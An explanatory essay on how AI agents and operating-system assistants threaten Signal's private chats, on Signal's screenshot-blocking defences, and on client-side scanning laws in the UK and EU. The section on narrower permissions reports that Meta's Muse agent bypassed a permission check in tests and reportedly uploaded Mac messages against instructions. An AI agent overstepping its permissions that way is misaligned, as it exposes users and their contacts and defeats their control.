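Asking the user for permission does much less to protect everyone else in the chat. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and answer a Mac user's text messages. The user has to install it and grant several permissions, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not start reading conversations just because the plugin is on. But one person told Fortune (2026) that the people he messages "will never know that I have a third party inside that application". *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a similar worry, that Muse could build up a memory of its users'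 friends and relatives.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that people in a chat have always had to trust each other. Bob could photograph his screen and share the picture with anyone, and Signal has never been able to stop him. But he would normally know he was doing it and choose which message to share. An agent may copy the whole chat while Bob is thinking about something else. Even if Alice knows that Bob is discreet, she may not know what settings his phone uses.

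Whittaker is right that one person's choice to use an agent can expose a whole group chat, and the risk grows with the size of the group. If each of eight people has a one in ten chance of using an agent that reads the chat, and they choose independently, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one of them does. Families and colleagues often use the same products, so the true figure could be quite different.

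### Could the operating system always see the screen?

Signal has always depended on the operating system to display its messages, and the system sometimes keeps copies. Techlore, a privacy site, describes how the FBI recovered deleted Signal messages from a suspect's iPhone after the app had been removed. The phone had stored the text of incoming messages to show previews in notifications. No AI agent was involved, and turning off previews would have prevented the recovery.

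The outline of the Congress talk, in Calendify's *Ethics, Society & Politics*, includes the reply that operating systems used to carry out what users and apps asked of them, while an agent takes the initiative. An operating system can display a message without interpreting it, but an agent has to interpret the message and may keep the information for later tasks. Whittaker is therefore describing a large increase in an old risk. Her argument is weaker if it implies that Signal could guarantee privacy on any device before agents arrived.

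### Local models and confidential computing

One remedy is to run the model on the phone, so that no company receives the messages. The digital rights group EFF thinks companies should do this when AI summarises or reads out notifications. This would remove much of the danger posed by companies and by anyone who can make them hand over data. But a thief with the unlocked phone could still read whatever the agent had stored, and an attacker could still trick an agent that can send messages.

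In Austin, Whittaker assumed that phones could not run a capable enough agent. That assumption is getting weaker as small models improve, but companies still send difficult requests to servers. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Apple plans to handle some requests on the phone and send complex ones to its Private Cloud Compute servers.

Muse, Meta's AI agent, now runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres. By default, Meta can use the requests that people send to its models, though they can turn this off. Confidential computing, the technique behind Marlinspike's chatbot Confer, could protect the data there. Meta hopes to release a confidential version of Muse by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Gizmodo reports that Marlinspike is helping Meta encrypt its AI chatbots.

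Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, calls confidential computing "not a complete solution" because the provider still decides how much privacy to offer. Signal uses the technique to match contacts, so she can hardly object to it in principle. But matching phone numbers is a narrow task, while an agent has to read whole conversations and act on them. Protected hardware can keep Meta from reading Alice's message but cannot stop Bob's agent from sending it to someone else.

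Whittaker is right that the data leaves Signal's control, but it could still be protected. With a well-designed confidential system, the remaining danger would come mostly from the agent's own actions.

### Narrower permissions

The agent could do much of the Christmas shopping without such broad access. Bob could type a list of presents instead of letting the agent read the family chat, give it a card with a spending limit, and approve each message before it goes out. Meta has built a check similar to that approval step into Muse. Axios reports that a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user.

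Narrow permissions are probably the best answer to Whittaker's argument, because an agent cannot leak a chat it has never seen. But they remove much of the convenience. Suleyman's idea was that Copilot would work out what people want so they wouldn't have to write a list. People may also approve requests without reading them if an agent asks too often.

The limits also have to work. Muse bypassed Connector in the Reuters tests. A magazine columnist has separately accused it of reading private chats on his Mac. According to AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026), Muse uploaded messages even when told not to. Paul reports that Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over how agents use their data.

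Some companies can refuse to deal with agents. JPMorgan Chase won't let them into customers' accounts, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site, according to Ma. Both companies control servers that an agent has to go through. Signal can't do this because the agent reads messages on the user's own device. Signal needs help from the companies that make the operating systems, some of which are building agents themselves.

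### Is an agent a backdoor?

Whittaker told Bloomberg that an agent with Copilot's access would be "a kind of a backdoor" into Signal. A backdoor is usually a hidden way in that a developer builds into a product, putting all its users at risk, while an agent affects only the chats of people who use one. Signal's encryption still keeps messages from phone networks, Signal's own servers and anyone who subpoenas Signal.

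Whittaker told Nolan that agents' access to messages "really nullifies our reason for being". That is too strong while many people can still hold conversations that no agent can read. It would be much closer to the truth if phone makers enabled message-reading agents by default. If half of all users had one, a chat of eight people would almost always include at least one person with an agent.

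## How Signal resists message reading by operating systems and by law

Signal cannot choose which AI tools its users run, but it can make its messages harder for those tools to copy. It began doing this on Windows in May 2025. It has resisted laws that would make it scan messages itself mostly by threatening to leave the countries concerned.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a "photographic memory" for a computer. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and saves the results in a searchable database. This can preserve messages that were supposed to disappear, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*. If Alice sends Bob a message set to vanish after an hour, Recall may still have a picture of it on his laptop months later.

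Microsoft withdrew Recall after a public outcry and brought it back a year later as an optional feature with an encrypted database. These changes help Bob, but Alice still has no say in whether he turns Recall on. Tiwari and Whittaker also call the database a "high-value target" because one break-in could expose everything that has appeared on the screen.

Microsoft gave developers no simple way to keep an app out of Recall, so Signal uses a Windows feature meant for copyrighted films. A streaming service can set a flag that marks its window as copyrighted, and Windows then shows the film on the monitor but leaves it out of screenshots. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Signal sets the same flag by default on Windows 11, so Recall captures a black rectangle instead of the chat.

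The flag works only as long as Windows honours it, so Signal depends on Microsoft for protection from Recall. Microsoft could easily do more, since it already keeps private browser windows out of Recall by default. jlund asks for messaging apps to get at least the same treatment.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Signal announced similar protections against the assistants in phones. Google's Gemini and Siri AI, the new Siri that Apple introduced with iOS 27, can both read what is on the screen to answer questions about it. Signal's defence differs from one operating system to the next:

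| System | What Signal does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Blocks screenshots by default | Microsoft offers no separate control for Recall |
| iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots by default | Siri AI captures the screen to read it |
| Android | Blocks screenshots after detecting an assistant that is trying to read the screen | A permanent block would confuse users on many phones |
| macOS | Has no equivalent protection | Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots |

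On an iPhone, the setting is called "Block Siri AI". When Pogorelec took a screenshot with it on, the image showed only the Signal logo on a white background. The setting also stops screen recordings, and users can pause it for ten minutes, according to *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default* (Levytam, 2026).

Android is harder because so many companies make Android phones. On many of these phones, once Signal has disabled screenshots, it cannot detect an attempt to take one, so the attempt would fail without explanation. Signal therefore waits until an assistant requests the screen's contents, then turns on its "Screen security" setting and shows a prompt that lets the user turn it off again. Signal then does not show the prompt again for 90 days, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), which draws on Signal's published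 code. Users can also turn the setting on themselves.

A Mac can protect a window from continuous screen recording, but not from the single screenshots that most agents take. Signal therefore advises Mac users to exclude the app from Siri in Apple's settings. This does not stop agents from other companies.

The update would probably not have prevented the access that Reuters reproduced with Meta's Muse, because blocking screenshots does not protect Android notifications and Signal does not block screenshots on the Mac. Whittaker acknowledges the problem of third-party agents and asks for tools against them, particularly those that use accessibility permissions as "a skeleton key".

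### What the protections cost

Users have to turn off Signal's Windows screenshot block before they can capture a threat to show the police or a recipe to share. This is a minor inconvenience, since the setting is easy to change. The block is a bigger problem for people with poor eyesight, because screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly while it is on. If they turn it off to read their messages, they also expose the people who write to them.

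Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete because an agent with access to files might also find Signal content already stored on the device.

Alice's settings protect only her own devices. If Bob turns the block off or reads the chat on a Mac, an assistant there can still capture what she wrote. Signal can make this less likely by choosing safe defaults, since most people never change them.

### What Signal wants from Apple, Google and Microsoft

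Signal spent months investigating iOS and Android to find out what their assistants do with an app's data, because the companies had not documented it well. It now has two demands:

1. **An opt-out for apps.** Developers should have an easy, documented way to keep AI out of their apps. It should cover the screen, files, notifications and the other channels through which apps share data, without breaking the app's main functions.
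2. **Proper documentation.** The companies should publish how their agents get at data and what they do with it.

The second demand is hard to object to, because outsiders cannot judge a privacy promise without knowing where the data goes. When EFF asked Google what happens to notifications that Gemini reads, Google replied that it "builds technical data protections that safeguard user data". EFF concluded that no technical barrier kept Google from accessing the text.

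The opt-out is more contentious because it would let a developer decide for the user. A blind person, for example, may want an assistant to read Signal messages aloud. Meta could also use an opt-out to keep Gemini out of WhatsApp while leaving its own assistant in. A default block that users can turn off would avoid most of these problems, and Signal's own settings already work this way. Signal has not said whether users could override the opt-out it is asking for.

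EFF had instead asked for a user control, which Apple provided in October 2026 with iOS 27.2, as Klosowski (2026) reports in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. Under "Excluded Apps", users can choose which apps Siri may not read. If a user excludes Signal, Siri cannot answer questions about anything on Signal's screen. This is an improvement, but each user has to find the setting. Apple does not offer Siri AI on iPhones in the EU or mainland China, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), so the problem does not yet arise on iPhones there.

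Google has no such list for Gemini's automatic screen reading. Users can turn it off only for all apps at once.

The companies have said little publicly about Signal's demands. Smalley (2026) reports in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* that Apple did not immediately respond to questions and that Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Whittaker says that Google and Apple are talking to Signal and that she is "cautiously optimistic".

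If the talks fail, Signal has little leverage. In 2025, jlund warned that Signal would stop supporting platforms that became unsuitable for private apps. Signal could survive without Windows, but almost everyone uses it on a phone running Apple's or Google's software.

### How client-side scanning works

Governments want to read some messages too, mainly to find images of child sexual abuse. End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from searching for these images on its servers. Client-side scanning instead checks messages or images on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, and reports matches.

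A scanner can look for known illegal images. An organisation such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, confirms that an image is illegal and adds a short digital fingerprint of it to a list. Software on the phone computes a fingerprint for each picture that Bob sends and compares it with the list. Good fingerprints still match if someone resizes the picture. But the scanner can't match an image that nobody has reported, because its fingerprint isn't on the list.

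To find new images, a scanner needs an AI classifier, a model that estimates whether a picture shows abuse. Companies can also train one to recognise grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Classifiers are applied to material that wasn't in their training data, and they can mistake innocent pictures for abuse. In 2021, Google's software flagged photos that a father in San Francisco had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, The New York Times reported in 2022.

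### Apple's abandoned plan

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple would have learned about matches only after an account had around 30 of them, a threshold meant to make false accusations extremely rare. Its staff would then have checked the matches.

Security researchers objected that a government could make Apple add other images to the list, such as political posters. They also soon produced pairs of quite different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple's plan was one of the most careful versions of client-side scanning, but the company paused it within a month and dropped it in December 2022. Apple later gave the risk of wider surveillance, a central criticism of client-side scanning, as one of its reasons.

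### The British law

The UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It allows the regulator, Ofcom, to order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. In February 2023, Whittaker told the BBC that Signal would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption.

Parliament kept the power, but shortly before the bill passed, the government said that Ofcom would use it on private messages only when technically feasible. Ministers accepted that suitable technology did not yet exist, and Signal stayed in the UK.

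Ofcom can only require technology that meets minimum accuracy standards approved by the government. It consulted on draft standards from December 2024 to March 2025 and had not ordered any scanning of private messages by then. The concession may have suited both sides, but it does not ban scanning, and a later government could decide that the technology is ready.

### The EU's Chat Control proposal

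In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have forced services to scan encrypted messages. Opponents call it Chat Control. Whittaker said repeatedly that Signal would leave the EU rather than comply.

In 2025, the German government publicly opposed scanning people who are under no suspicion. That November, the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, dropped the obligation to scan all private messages. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an article reporting opponents' fear that the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". Signal's threat may have helped change the proposal, but many other groups were also protesting.

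The negotiations have since turned to voluntary scanning, which Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo already do. A temporary law passed in July 2026 allows it until April 2028, but only for messages without end-to-end encryption. By late November, the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about the rest:

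- At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming.
- Other governments wanted to leave out grooming, and some of them new images as well.
- The European Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved in advance by a judge.

Then a leaked document put the agreement on encryption in doubt. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which is leading the talks for the governments, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against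 scanning everyone's chats.

As of 5 December 2026, negotiators have not reached a final agreement. Their next session is on 8 December, and the temporary law will stay in force if the talks fail. Even the Irish proposal would not force Signal to scan, because scanning would be voluntary. The greater danger to Signal is that a later law makes scanning compulsory once other encrypted apps have shown that it can be done.

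### An illustration of false alarms

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false reports if its target is rare. Suppose a classifier checks 10 billion messages, of which one in a million is illegal. If it detects 90 per cent of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it will flag 9,000 illegal messages and about 10 million legal ones. These numbers are hypothetical.

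| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal messages | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Lawful messages | 9,999,990,000 | about 10 million | about 9.99 billion |

Only about one in 1,100 flagged messages is illegal. If a person needs ten seconds to check each flagged message, checking them all takes nearly 28,000 hours, most of it spent reading strangers' lawful messages.

A second check would help. If another classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 8,100 illegal messages and only 10,000 lawful ones. In practice, two classifiers will often misclassify the same picture, so the gain would be smaller.

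The calculation is a strong objection to using classifiers on everyone's messages. It is a much weaker objection to matching known images, which can have a far lower false alarm rate. Apple's plan lowered the risk further by requiring many matches from the same account.

### The case for scanning

Each time someone shares an abuse image, it harms the person shown. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Software that compares image fingerprints does not have to understand the rest of a user's chats, and few people would object to it if they could be sure it would never look for anything else.

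The case for finding new material is more urgent because a new image may come from abuse that is still going on, and detecting it could lead the police to a child in danger. A child being groomed may not realise what is happening, and the groomer will not report it. In December 2025, the children's rights network Eurochild quoted a coalition of advocates who wanted permanent permission to search for every form of abuse, including grooming. The Commission adds that legal uncertainty discourages some companies from searching.

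Some of the evidence in the debate has little to do with encryption. Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. TikTok can search the videos on its own servers, without a scanner on anyone's phone.

Opponents of client-side scanning mostly worry that a scanner could be used to find more than abuse images. A phone would process the fingerprint of a banned leaflet in the same way, and users cannot inspect the list of fingerprints being searched for. In 2021, a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Determined offenders could also avoid scanning, because Signal's code is public and someone could build a version without the scanner.

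Investigating abuse doesn't require scanning everyone's messages. A child or parent can report messages they have received, and police can search a suspect's phone. But these methods depend on a complaint or an existing suspect. Scanning would catch some careless offenders whom nobody had suspected, and by refusing to do it, Signal accepts that some of them will escape.

### Is a scanner like an agent?

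A scanner required by law and an agent chosen by the user both read messages on the phone, and both affect everyone in the conversation. If Bob's phone scans the messages it receives, it scans those from Alice whether or not her phone has a scanner.

But an agent is, at least in principle, there for Bob's benefit, and he can limit what it reads or remove it. Scanning is done for the authorities, and a law requiring it would achieve little if people could switch it off. A scanner's mistakes are also more serious, since a false report can lead the police to visit someone's home, while an agent's mistake is more likely to lose someone money or embarrass them.

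On the other hand, a scanner that only matches known images collects much less than an agent, which may take in the whole chat. The scanner reports a few matches and can ignore everything else. If nobody ever expanded it, it could be less intrusive for Alice than Bob's shopping assistant.

AI agents could also make compulsory scanning easier to introduce. Once software on most phones can read and interpret messages, a government could ask Apple, Google or Microsoft to have an existing assistant scan them, instead of persuading Signal to build a scanner. Signal's threat to leave would not prevent this, though none of the current proposals would require it.
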